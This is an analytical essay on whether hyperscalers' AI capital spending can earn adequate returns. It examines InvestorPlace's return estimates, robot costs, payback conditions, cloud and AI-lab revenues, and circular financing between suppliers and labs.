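The case for a generational return depends most on robots. InvestorPlace expects margins of 50-60% on consumer AI, 35-45% on knowledge work and 20-30% on robots. At the middle of each range, robots would account for $1.08 trillion of the $2.17 trillion in total operating profit. Without them, return on invested capital would be about 13%.

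The robot estimate is also the least well supported. If sellers charged 20% of the pay they replaced, as in knowledge work, and robots did 40% of all physical work, revenue would be $3.1 trillion. To reach the estimated $4.3 trillion, sellers would have to charge 28%. But InvestorPlace applies the 40% only to physical work that machines can take over. If that is half of all physical work, sellers would have to charge 55%, which would leave employers much less reason to switch to robots.

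InvestorPlace says humanoid robots must also get cheaper, from $20,000-30,000 each to $15,000-20,000. It points out that solar module prices have fallen by more than 90% in two decades and lithium-ion battery prices by nearly 85% since 2010. Those are good reasons to expect cheaper robots, but the robots must also do the job well enough to replace a person.

### The capital leaves out the robots themselves

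The $14 trillion pays for data centers and their equipment and power. But InvestorPlace expects the sellers to lease out robots, which someone would have to own.

By a rough estimate, including robots in the industry's capital lowers ROIC from 28% to 18%. If each robot works around the clock and replaces three workers, the industry needs 400 million robots to replace 1.2 billion workers, which is 40% of 3 billion. At $17,500 each, the robots cost $7 trillion. If the average robot is halfway through its life, the companies' accounts show them at $3.5 trillion, which raises total capital to $9.9 trillion. If machines can take over only half of physical work, the industry needs half as many robots and ROIC is about 22%.

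The assumption that each robot replaces three workers is favorable. If each replaced only one, it would earn $3,600 a year. A $17,500 robot that lasts five years loses $3,500 of its value annually, which would leave $100 a year for electricity, repairs and profit.

The share of spending that goes to replacements is also in dispute. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic named Brightman as saying that most of the hyperscalers' spending was maintenance and only about a third went to expansion. Advisor Perspectives' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) calls such maintenance spending "capital churn". It contrasts AI equipment, which lasts about five years, with steel mills and railroad tracks, which lasted more than 40.

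Using Brightman's figure, that only a third of spending expands capacity, in InvestorPlace's formula raises ROIC to 34%. That can't be right, because equipment that wears out faster doesn't make an investment better. ROIC rises only because the formula keeps profit at $1.77 trillion even though the companies end up with less working equipment. To add the same $5.9 trillion of capital under Brightman's figure, they would have to spend about $885 billion a year. Subtracting the cost of the extra replacements from profit gives an ROIC of about 25%.

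Spending is also unlikely to stay at $700 billion a year. By the summer, the four largest companies already planned to spend more than that in 2026. After Amazon's October call, 华尔街见闻 reported that the company expects its spending to rise significantly in 2027. If spending reached $1 trillion a year and revenue stayed the same, ROIC would be about 20%. InvestorPlace considers that level of spending defensible too, and it might be with a 20% return.

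### Who would receive the $7 trillion?

InvestorPlace divides the whole AI industry's revenue by the hyperscalers' capital, but other companies will keep some of that revenue. Suppose a law firm pays an AI lab $100, and the lab pays a cloud company $60 for computing power. The lab keeps $40 for its researchers, other costs and shareholders. If hyperscalers received 60% of the $7 trillion at the same margin, their ROIC would be 17%.

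Labs and hyperscalers overlap. Alphabet develops leading models, and Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic that produced $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains in the third quarter of 2025. An estimate could reasonably cover the whole industry, but then it would have to include the labs' capital and the years of losses they need to recover.

InvestorPlace's sales pitch weakens its own case by telling readers that in every technological revolution "the real money goes to the platform that sits on top", and that Google and Facebook eventually gained far more from the internet than Cisco and Intel did. If AI follows that pattern, much of the profit will go to companies that rent data centers from others, though some hyperscalers may also own successful platforms. Mihaljevic, writing for the investors' network MOI Global, likewise thinks newer, more agile companies and old commodity businesses may capture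 most of the value.

Customers could also keep more than InvestorPlace expects. InvestorPlace bases its 20% share on the history of business software, and such software is often hard to replace. At the end of October, Amazon's Andy Jassy predicted that six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years, according to Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*. When several models can do the same job, sellers have to compete on price, which then tends to follow the cost of computing. That cost may be far below a fifth of a lawyer's salary.

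Jassy saw this as good news for Amazon, which sells access to many competing models through its Bedrock service. Amazon can profit whichever model wins, as long as rival sellers don't undercut it. His forecast is more worrying for the labs, whose revenue is included in InvestorPlace's $7 trillion.

### From ROIC in year 20 to an investor's yearly return

Even if every input were right, investors would not earn 28% a year, because ROIC in year 20 covers a single year and doesn't account for how long they waited for it. InvestorPlace acknowledges the wait and estimates that ROIC will not pass 12% until around year nine or ten.

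The internal rate of return (IRR) accounts for how long investors wait for their money. It is the constant yearly rate at which the present value of what they receive equals the present value of what they pay in. Someone who pays $100 today and receives $121 in two years has an IRR of 10%, because $100 growing at 10% a year becomes $121 in two years.

InvestorPlace gives no yearly figures, but a simple path fits its description. ROIC starts at minus 0.5% in year one and rises by 1.5 points a year, so it passes 12% between years nine and ten and reaches 28% in year 20. Investors start with $0.5 trillion of capital and add $0.295 trillion a year. Depreciation covers the cost of replacing old equipment, so the cash left for investors each year is after-tax profit minus the capital they add that year. The table shows selected years, in trillions of dollars.

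| Year | Capital | ROIC | Profit after tax | Cash to investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | | | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.5% | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 5.5% | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 3.45 | 13% | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| 15 | 4.93 | 20.5% | 1.01 | +0.71 |
| 20 | 6.40 | 28% | 1.79 | +1.50 |

Investors pay in about $2 trillion over the first eight years and don't get it all back until year 15. If the business is worth nothing after year 20, their IRR is about 11%, slightly less than the 12% that InvestorPlace says they require. The largest profits add little to the return because they come so late. Discounted at 12% a year, a dollar received in year 20 is worth only 10 cents today. If the first $0.5 trillion is left out because the companies have already spent it, the IRR rises to 14%.

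A business earning $1.79 trillion a year would surely be worth something in year 20. The next table adds a version in which investors can sell the business for the $6.4 trillion of capital tied up in it. For the bear and bull cases, the table scales every year's profit down or up in proportion to ROIC in year 20.

| Case | ROIC in year 20 | IRR if worth nothing after year 20 | IRR if worth its capital |
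|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 7.7% | negative | 5% |
| Middle | 28% | 11% | 14% |
| Bull | 49% | 19% | 21% |

A buyer might pay more than $6.4 trillion. If profits stayed at $1.79 trillion forever and the buyer required a 12% annual return, the business would be worth $14.9 trillion and the original investors' IRR would be 16.5%. That assumes no competitor or new technology ever cuts into the profits, which is optimistic for this industry. On InvestorPlace's inputs, 14-16% is therefore a reasonable estimate for the middle case, which would be a good return but about half the advertised rate.

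Adding the $3.5 trillion cost of the robots, spread evenly over the 20 years, removes most of the advantage. The IRR falls to about 10.5% if the business is worth its capital at the end of that period, and to about 12% if the profits last forever.

Accounting for inflation strengthens the optimists' case. InvestorPlace uses today's wages throughout, though wages will probably be higher in 20 years. If pay, prices and construction costs all rose by 2.5% a year, each positive IRR would be almost three points higher, and even the version with robots would pass 12%. But that version counts the labs' revenue as the hyperscalers' own. If the labs kept 40% of it, the return would fall well below 12% again.

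### Jensen Huang and the demand for computing

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a more direct case on the company's February earnings call. He said the world had been investing $300-400 billion a year in conventional computing, and that AI needs 1,000 times as much computation. He argued that companies will pay for this capacity as long as people value what AI produces. *Tech companies are spending an unprecedented $700 billion this year* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Huang measured this output in tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, and concluded that the world needed "a lot more than $700 billion" of capacity. Fortune (2026) reported that he also told analysts that "compute equals revenues", because revenue cannot grow without new capacity.

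That is true of a cloud company that is turning customers away, but the extra revenue may still not cover the cost of the capacity, as happened with the servers that earned $35 million a year.

Falling costs also make the thousandfold increase less impressive. InvestorPlace says the cost of running AI models falls roughly tenfold every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, in three to four and a half years, 1,000 times as much use would cost no more than today's use does now. Spending will keep rising only if use grows faster than costs fall.

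AI spending has so far grown fast enough to keep Nvidia's sales rising. In February, when Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $68.1 billion, Oreskovic suggested that Huang's remarks might one day mark the peak of a bubble. In November, the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. Nvidia said its data center revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $107.6 billion. Wheatley (2026) noted in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that the November earnings call was the company's first since Huang's resignation.

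These figures are strong evidence of demand for chips but weak evidence of high returns for the companies buying them, because Nvidia's revenue is its customers' cost. More than half of that revenue came from the five hyperscalers in February. Oreskovic calculated that if those companies doubled their spending every year, they would be spending $5.6 trillion by 2029. That is 80% of the revenue InvestorPlace expects the whole industry to earn at maturity.

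Huang had an obvious interest in encouraging the spending, but Nvidia had also backed his forecast with its own money, raising its supply commitments from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in a single quarter. The company would lose heavily if demand suddenly stopped, but it could still do very well from several more years of sales even if its customers came to regret the purchases.

### Andy Jassy and the delay before the cash arrives

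Jassy's argument is mostly about timing. In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, he wrote that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them. The buildings then last more than 30 years, and the chips and servers five to six. When the business grows very fast, each year's new spending is larger than the cash coming in from earlier projects, so free cash flow falls even if every project is profitable.

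In the earlier example, a company buys $100 million of servers, which bring in $28 million a year after tax. It buys another $200 million of servers the next year and another $400 million the year after. Its free cash flow is minus $72 million in the first year, minus $116 million in the second, and minus $204 million in the third, even though every server earns more than its cost of capital.

Bad investments produce almost the same cash flows. If each $100 million of servers brings in only $24 million a year, free cash flow in successive years is minus $76 million, minus $128 million and minus $232 million. An outsider who sees only the cash flow can hardly tell the two companies apart until their growth slows.

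Jassy wrote that Amazon was not spending about $200 billion "on a hunch", because customers had already committed to a substantial portion of what AWS would build. OpenAI alone had committed more than $100 billion. He also expected Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, to save tens of billions of dollars in capital spending a year at scale and to add several percentage points to Amazon's operating margin compared with using other companies' chips. A company that buys all its chips from Nvidia would not have this advantage.

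The results since then support him. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS revenue rose 39% to $46.0 billion in the third quarter and operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. At an annual rate, the increase in operating income is $25.6 billion, or about $20 billion after a 21% tax. Amazon had spent about $116 billion on property and equipment in the 12 months to September 2025. If that spending produced all of the increase, the after-tax return was about 17% in the first year or so.

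This is only a rough check. The $116 billion includes warehouses and replacement equipment, which makes the return look too low. Some of the extra profit came from older equipment or from data centers Amazon paid for later, which makes the return look too high. Customers were also paying prices set during a shortage. Still, a result of this size is hard to reconcile with the claim that Amazon's spending is already earning a poor return.

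Investors were less impressed by the cash flow. Over the same 12 months of rapid AWS growth, Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, even though InvestorPlace had expected the hyperscalers to fund the early losses from their own cash. The shares fell 7% in after-hours trading on the results, which also included weaker sales than analysts expected (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

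Jassy now expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion of yearly revenue within five to ten years. Its revenue is running at $184 billion a year, so two years of 40% growth would bring it to about $360 billion. AWS would then need to grow 14% a year to reach $1 trillion in ten years, or 40% a year for three more years to reach it in five. The slower path looks achievable for a business with this much demand, but the return also depends on how much Amazon has to spend to reach that revenue.

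The contracts are Jassy's best evidence, but they protect Amazon only if its customers can pay. Greg Jensen's July warning about the labs' funding puts that in doubt. If OpenAI failed to pay, Amazon would have to find other customers for the capacity, probably at a lower price.

### Capacity as an option on much more capable AI

InvestorPlace's boldest argument is that its own estimate is far too low. It thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually any cognitive task at least as well as a person, is plausible within five to ten years. AGI could take over much of the $15 trillion the world spends each year on professional and business services. InvestorPlace therefore sees the hyperscalers as "buying an option on a discontinuity", and thinks those that already own computing power when AGI arrives will have an enormous lead.

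An option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. The buyer can lose only what they paid but may gain many times as much, so an option can be worth buying even when it will probably expire worthless.

Suppose a data center costs $100 billion. If AI improves gradually, the data center will bring in cash worth $70 billion, a loss of $30 billion. If AGI arrives, the data center will bring in $400 billion, a gain of $300 billion. The company breaks even on average if the probability of AGI is 30 ÷ 330, or about 9%. A company that thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in time should build, even though the most likely result is a loss.

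*AI Capex Arms Race*, a March 2026 post by a commentator who doubts that current spending is sustainable, takes a version of this argument seriously. The post argues that the right time to build for a new platform is before it fully exists, and that companies overbuilt railroads and fiber-optic networks that later ran at capacity.

AI chips don't stay useful for as long as railroads and fiber, which could sit idle until demand arrived. Jassy expects the chips that Amazon installs in 2026 to last five to six years, so if AGI arrives in eight years, the company would have to buy a second set to keep its option. In the example, if AGI can arrive only during the life of the second set, the company first loses $30 billion on the old one, and the break-even probability doubles to about 18%. Brightman's point about maintenance also applies, since hyperscalers have to replace a large part of their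 equipment every year just to keep the same capacity.

Land, power connections and buildings last much longer than chips. A company that mainly wanted an option on AGI could secure the land, power and buildings now and order most of its chips later, when it knew more. This would cost far less, but it would risk a shortage of chips when the company needed them most. Companies already filling their buildings with chips need customers for them right away.

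The size of the gain is also uncertain. InvestorPlace expects AGI to cost fractions of a cent per query and still bring in trillions of dollars. Both could happen if people made a vast number of queries. But if several companies could offer AGI, competition would push its price toward its cost, and most of the benefit would go to users. For the owners to make the gains in the example, AGI would have to stay scarce, either because few companies had it or because there was too little computing power to run it.

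InvestorPlace adds that the US is competing with China, so even an investment that loses money could be worthwhile for its strategic value. That may be a good reason for a government to support data centers, but unless the government pays for them, the companies' shareholders bear the loss while the whole country receives the benefit.

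## How much must AI earn, and how much does it earn?

To repay one year's capital spending of $700 billion, AI has to bring in about $257 billion in the first year. Six consecutive years of such spending would raise the required revenue to about $1.4 trillion a year. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $130 billion, and annualized revenue at the three largest cloud businesses was $157 billion higher than a year earlier. Those two figures overlap, and much of the argument about payback is over which revenue to count.

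### The payback condition

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give a simple condition for AI infrastructure to pay for itself:

AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ *L* + running costs + *r* × *K*

Here *L* is the useful life of the equipment in years, *r* is the cost of capital and *K* is the capital invested. All the terms are yearly amounts.

The first term is depreciation, which on $700 billion of capex is $117 billion a year if the equipment lasts six years. Six years is too short for buildings and may be too long for AI chips, and a shorter life would raise the amount AI must earn each year.

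Running costs include power, cooling, networking, staff and maintenance. The companies don't publish these costs separately for AI, so the calculation needs an assumption. In the earlier server example, equipment that cost $100 million needed $10 million a year to run. Applying the same 10% here gives running costs of $70 billion a year.

The last term is the return investors could have earned elsewhere at the same risk. At a 10% cost of capital, $700 billion of invested capital has to earn $70 billion in the first year. This term shrinks as the equipment wears out, because less capital remains tied up in it.

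The total for the first year is 117 + 70 + 70 = $257 billion. By the sixth year it falls to $198 billion. A steady $231 billion a year for six years would give investors the same 10%.

If running costs were 20% of the purchase price, the first-year requirement would rise from $257 billion to $327 billion. The $257 billion also excludes tax, and a 20% tax on profit would raise it to about $274 billion. But CreditSights estimated that only 75% of the spending is for AI, which would reduce the $257 billion to $193 billion.

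### Several years in a row

The companies will keep building after the first year. Each new year of spending adds to the amount AI must earn, while the earlier equipment still has to earn back its cost. The table assumes spending of $700 billion a year and gives figures in billions of dollars.

| Year of building | Revenue required that year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 257 |
| 2 | 502 |
| 3 | 735 |
| 4 | 957 |
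| 5 | 1,167 |
| 6 and after | 1,365 |

The requirement levels off in year six because old equipment then retires as fast as new equipment arrives. AI accounts for three-quarters of the final figure, or about $1 trillion.

Data center owners have to receive this $1.4 trillion a year, so customers may have to pay more than that. If AI labs bought all the computing power and kept $40 of every $100 their customers paid, customers would have to spend about $2.3 trillion a year.

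Other estimates of the revenue AI must earn vary widely, partly because they cover different amounts of building. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) started with $431 billion of AI capex in 2026 and assumed it would last five years. Annual depreciation was $86 billion and interest at 5% was $22 billion, for a total of $108 billion. He allowed for running costs by assuming a 60% gross margin, so the required annual revenue was $108 billion ÷ 0.6, or $180 billion. With a three-year life, it was $276 billion.

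Tunguz compared the $180 billion with current AI revenue of $35 billion and concluded that the companies were betting on fivefold growth in five years. But $180 billion pays for only one year of building. If the companies spent $431 billion in each of those five years, they would need about $900 billion by his method, or 26 times current revenue. His 5% also covers only the cost of borrowing, and shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do.

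*AI Capex Arms Race* cites two larger estimates of the revenue AI needs. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia put it at $600 billion a year, and the consulting firm Bain put it at $2 trillion. Bain thought even very rapid adoption would produce only $1.2 trillion.

The same post estimates that AI revenue of perhaps $80-120 billion in 2026 would be about 0.25 times that year's AI capex of $450 billion, and its author doubts that a business can survive at that ratio. But a year's revenue doesn't have to repay a year's capex, because the equipment keeps earning in later years. Under the assumptions above, $450 billion of capex requires $165 billion of revenue in its first year, a ratio of 0.37. Adding the post's $300 billion of AI capex for 2025 raises the requirement to $270 billion. Revenue of $80-120 billion would still cover only 30-44% of that.

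### What the cloud businesses earn

All three large cloud businesses were growing quickly by the autumn. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled and its operating profit tripled in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release covers the same months but gives only a growth rate for its cloud platform Azure. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) gives the revenue in dollars. The table, in billions of dollars, includes Amazon's AWS for comparison.

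| July to September 2026 | Revenue | Growth in a year | Operating profit | Operating profit a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 46.0 | 39% | 17.8 | 11.4 |
| Azure | 33.2 | 48% | not published | not published |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| Total | 109.9 | 56% | | |

Together the three took in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, or $157 billion more at an annual rate. At AWS and Google Cloud, almost half of the extra revenue became operating profit. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported that Google Cloud's margin reached 36.2%, although some investors had feared it had already peaked. These profits are calculated after depreciation on the equipment in use, so the companies are not simply taking losses to increase sales.

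Microsoft is harder to judge because Azure belongs to a new division, Agents and Infra, that also includes Microsoft 365 office software and server licenses. The division earned an operating profit of $40.6 billion on revenue of $76.8 billion, according to 杨 (2026), in *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*. That is a margin of 53%, but it is very weak evidence of how Azure's newest data centers are performing.

### What the labs earn

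OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Wheatley (2026) reports in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* that Anthropic's revenue was higher, at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's year-over-year growth at 1,127%, which implies revenue of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

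OpenAI spent far more than Anthropic relative to its revenue. OpenAI's operating loss was more than $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Anthropic told investors it was profitable on an adjusted basis, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. That measure leaves out some costs. With all operating costs included, Anthropic lost $567 million, or about three cents per dollar of revenue.

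Labs often describe their sales as a run rate, which is sales from a recent period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year. When sales are growing quickly, this gives a higher figure than the last quarter would. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). But Anthropic warned in its filing that growth might slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026).

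OpenAI's growth may have slowed already. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, but a company that buys computing power in expectation of growth will soon have trouble paying its bills if that growth doesn't come.

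Even Anthropic needs far more revenue to meet its commitments. It has promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages about $106 billion a year, while Anthropic's annualized revenue is $81 billion and must also cover staff and other costs. At its recent growth rate, revenue would pass $106 billion a year within months, but the commitments would become a serious burden if growth slowed sharply.

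### Meta's return through advertising

Meta can earn a return on AI without selling it. Better models can choose posts and videos that keep people on Facebook and Instagram longer, and show them ads they are more likely to click. Advertisers then pay more, and the money appears in Meta's accounts as ordinary advertising revenue.

The midpoint of Meta's summer forecast for 2026 capex was $135 billion. Assuming the same six-year life, running costs and cost of capital, that equipment has to bring in about $50 billion in its first year to meet the payback condition. CreditSights' estimate of Meta's capex as a share of revenue implies 2026 revenue of about $230 billion. AI would therefore have to make Meta's revenue more than a fifth larger than it would be without the new equipment.

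Nobody can observe that other company. Meta can use old and new models for different groups of users and measure the difference, but outsiders see only total revenue, which also depends on the economy, the number of users and how many ads Meta shows. Some of the gain may come from rival sellers of advertising, which would be a return for Meta's shareholders but would add nothing to the industry's total revenue.

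Google's results show that heavier use does not always bring faster revenue growth. Sundar Pichai said search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, but revenue from Search and related products grew by 12%, down from 17% in the second quarter and 19% in the first. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors thought investors needed to see Search accelerating because they feared AI was "cannibalizing the franchise", according to Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*.

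But slow growth doesn't prove that AI spending on Search is wasted. If people would otherwise have moved to ChatGPT, AI may have saved revenue that Google would have lost. That revenue is as valuable as new revenue, but it doesn't show up as growth. Wang and Chen call this kind of capital spending defensive and point out that it can still destroy value if the new capacity earns a low return.

### Why estimates of AI revenue differed several-fold

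Early in 2026, estimates of the same companies' AI revenue could differ by a factor of eight, depending on what analysts counted. Tunguz's $35 billion covered only the hyperscalers' direct sales of AI. He acknowledged that it excluded AI in Search, recommendations and Microsoft's Copilot assistants, as well as AI used by the companies' own engineers. *AI Capex Arms Race* put direct AI revenue across the whole industry at $40-60 billion in 2025. An analyst could also count all the revenue of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, about $280 billion a year in the autumn of 2025, by arguing that customers came to them partly for AI.

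Each of these counts can be defended. Suppose the seller of a $30-a-month office software subscription adds an AI assistant and raises the price to $40. A narrow count includes only the extra $10. A broad count includes all $40, because the customer might have left for a competitor without the assistant. If the seller adds the assistant without raising the price, the narrow count is zero. Wang and Chen list measuring AI revenue as an unsolved research problem, since public companies bundle AI with their other products and seldom report it separately.

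Counting only the growth in cloud revenue is a useful compromise. It excludes earlier business, but it still includes revenue from customers who moved ordinary databases and websites to the cloud. It also omits AI revenue that replaced older spending, such as when a company switched from renting conventional servers to renting AI processors.

The range is similar for the latest figures, at annual rates:

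| What to count | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales | $107 billion |
| One year's growth at AWS, Azure and Google Cloud | $157 billion |
| All revenue at the three cloud businesses | $439 billion |

Adding the first two rows would count some revenue twice. In the earlier law firm example, the lab and the cloud company together report $160 of revenue, but the customer spent only $100. The overlap can be very large. An analysis of Microsoft's filings traced about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI, as Corden (2026) reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*.

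The lab may also be spending money that didn't come from customers. OpenAI's costs in the third quarter were about $21 billion, and its customers covered only $10 billion. Investors, including some of its suppliers, had to cover the rest. A cloud company that receives $60 from OpenAI has earned $60 whether the money came from customers or investors, but those sales will last only as long as OpenAI can raise money or its customers pay enough to cover its costs.

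Hyperscalers can also be one another's customers. Amazon listed Meta and Oracle among the companies that had signed new AWS agreements. When Meta rents computing power from AWS, Amazon's AI revenue rises, but so do Meta's costs, which its advertising revenue has to cover.

Which revenue to count therefore depends on the question. To judge whether Amazon will recover its spending, an investor should count what AWS receives, including payments from AI labs. To judge whether the AI industry as a whole can support itself, they should count only what outside customers pay, count it once, and compare it with the combined costs of the labs and data centers.

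Even a single lab's revenue can be uncertain. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion, compared with $70 billion in earlier reports. *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* (Hindustan Times, 2026) said investors had miscalculated when comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, but Landymore wrote that OpenAI had given investors the higher figure a month before. The $20 billion gap is more than half of the total AI revenue Tunguz estimated earlier in the year.

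### Nvidia's sales and the cost of the boom

Wang and Chen treat Nvidia's sales as evidence of real demand. The company's data center sales grew from $75.2 billion in the quarter that ended in April to the $107.6 billion it reported in November.

Nvidia's revenue, however, is part of capex in the payback condition. Under the assumptions above, the buyers of $107.6 billion of chips need about $39 billion of revenue from those chips in the first year. Each record quarter at Nvidia therefore raises the amount its customers must earn. Wang and Chen add that customers may order more than they need during a shortage and cut back once supplies improve, so chip sales can exceed buyers' actual demand for computing power.

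### What fast growth establishes

Wang and Chen describe the steps every AI investment has to complete. The spending must become usable computing power, customers must pay for that power and get value from it, and the company must keep enough of that value as free cash flow. The evidence for the early steps is strong. Andy Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up", D'Innocenzio reported. The last step is still incomplete at Amazon and Alphabet, where free cash flow is negative.

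Growth in use can also overstate growth in revenue. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to AI models, the number of tokens rose nearly 17-fold in a year, while spending by Fortune 500 companies rose nearly sevenfold. These figures cover different groups of customers, but if they applied to the same group, the average price per token would have fallen by almost 60%.

Revenue growth is better evidence, but investors also need to know what the newest equipment earns. Suppose a company has $200 billion of older capital that earns $50 billion a year after tax, a return of 25%. It invests another $100 billion, which earns only $5 billion a year. The company now earns $55 billion on $300 billion, an average return of about 18%, which is still well above a 10% cost of capital. But the incremental return, meaning the return on the new investment alone, is only 5%. The company has misallocated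 the $100 billion, which investors could miss if they looked only at the average return.

Alphabet's accounts allow a rough estimate of the incremental return. Google Cloud's quarterly operating profit rose by $7.5 billion in a year, which is about $30 billion at an annual rate, or $24 billion after a 21% tax. If Alphabet's entire 2025 capex of $91.4 billion produced this increase, the incremental return was 26%. The earlier estimate for Amazon was 17%, based on its spending in the 12 months to September 2025. Using its larger spending for calendar 2025 lowers that to about 15%.

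Both estimates depend heavily on how long new equipment takes to start earning. Amazon spent about $211 billion on property and equipment in the 12 months to September 2026, and dividing its extra AWS profit by that amount gives a return of only 9.5%. Using Alphabet's roughly $200 billion plan for 2026 lowers Google Cloud's return to 12%. These lower figures understate the return because much of that equipment had barely begun to operate or had not yet arrived. The two higher estimates are probably closer to what the 2025 spending has earned, and both are well above a 10% cost of capital.

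Alphabet also uses much of its equipment for Search and its own Gemini models, so counting only the cloud business's share of the capex would raise the return further. But customers paid prices raised by a shortage, and some used money from investors, so the return could fall even if the equipment stayed in heavy use.

The payback condition also implies how fast revenue has to grow from here. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft spent about $338 billion in 2025, which requires $124 billion of revenue in the first year. The $157 billion of cloud growth covers this if new equipment produced all of it, which is a generous assumption. Their 2026 plans total about $595 billion and raise the requirement to about $336 billion. To meet it by the autumn of 2027, their combined cloud revenue would have to grow by another 41%.

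That is less than the 56% they achieved in the past year, so the optimists have good reason to be confident about the next year. But the required growth will rise if spending does. Gerut reported that Alphabet alone could spend $300 billion in 2027. If the three companies together spent $800 billion that year, their cloud revenue would have to grow by about 45% the following year. Jassy's forecast of more than 40% growth at AWS in both 2027 and 2028 is roughly the rate that such spending would require.

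This growth test is too strict in that it counts spending on Amazon's warehouses and the machines behind Google Search against the cloud businesses. But it also attributes all of those businesses' ordinary growth to AI, which is too lenient.

Early success also leaves most of an investment's life untested. The $700 billion of equipment discussed above needs $231 billion in revenue a year for six years. If it earns that for three years and new competitors then cut the price of computing in half, annual revenue falls to about $115 billion while running costs stay at $70 billion. Discounted at 10%, the six years of cash are worth about $485 billion, so investors lose $215 billion even though revenue met the requirement for the first three years.

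## Does the demand depend on the suppliers' own money?

The demand depends partly on the suppliers' own money, though the two largest AI labs differ in how much. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times its computing bill. OpenAI still needed investors, some of them its suppliers, to pay about half of its costs. Analysts call it circular financing when a supplier funds a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products.

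### One dollar through the accounts

Suppose a cloud company pays $1 for new shares in an AI lab. The company has swapped $1 of cash for shares worth $1, so it records no expense. The lab then spends the dollar on the company's computing power, and the company records $1 of revenue. Providing that computing power costs the company 25 cents for electricity and staff and 40 cents in depreciation on servers it bought earlier, leaving an operating profit of 35 cents.

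A few months later, another investor buys new shares in the lab at a 50% higher price. The cloud company's shares are now worth $1.50, so it reports a further gain of 50 cents under "other income".

| Step | Supplier's profit | Supplier's cash | Where the cash goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier buys shares in the lab | 0 | −1.00 | To the lab |
| Lab buys computing | +1.00 | +1.00 | Back to the supplier |
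| Supplier runs the servers | −0.65 | −0.25 | To utilities and staff |
| New investor pays more for the lab's shares | +0.50 | 0 | From outside to the lab, not the supplier |
| Total | +0.85 | −0.25 | |

The supplier reports 85 cents of profit but has 25 cents less cash, even before counting what it paid for the servers. In effect, it has traded computing power for shares. That could be a very good trade if the lab succeeds, but the $1 of revenue is no evidence that anyone else wants what the lab sells.

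If a law firm had paid the lab that dollar for its services, the supplier would have made the same 35 cents of operating profit and ended up with 75 cents more cash. If a pension fund had instead bought a dollar of the lab's shares, the supplier would also have ended up with 75 cents more, but the lab would have needed another investor the next year.

Some of Anthropic's contracts come close to the example. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes Amazon's agreement to provide up to $15 billion more in financing, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon. Broadcom, a chipmaker, leases equipment to Anthropic and also offers it a credit line to pay the rent.

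### Why forecasts can be too high

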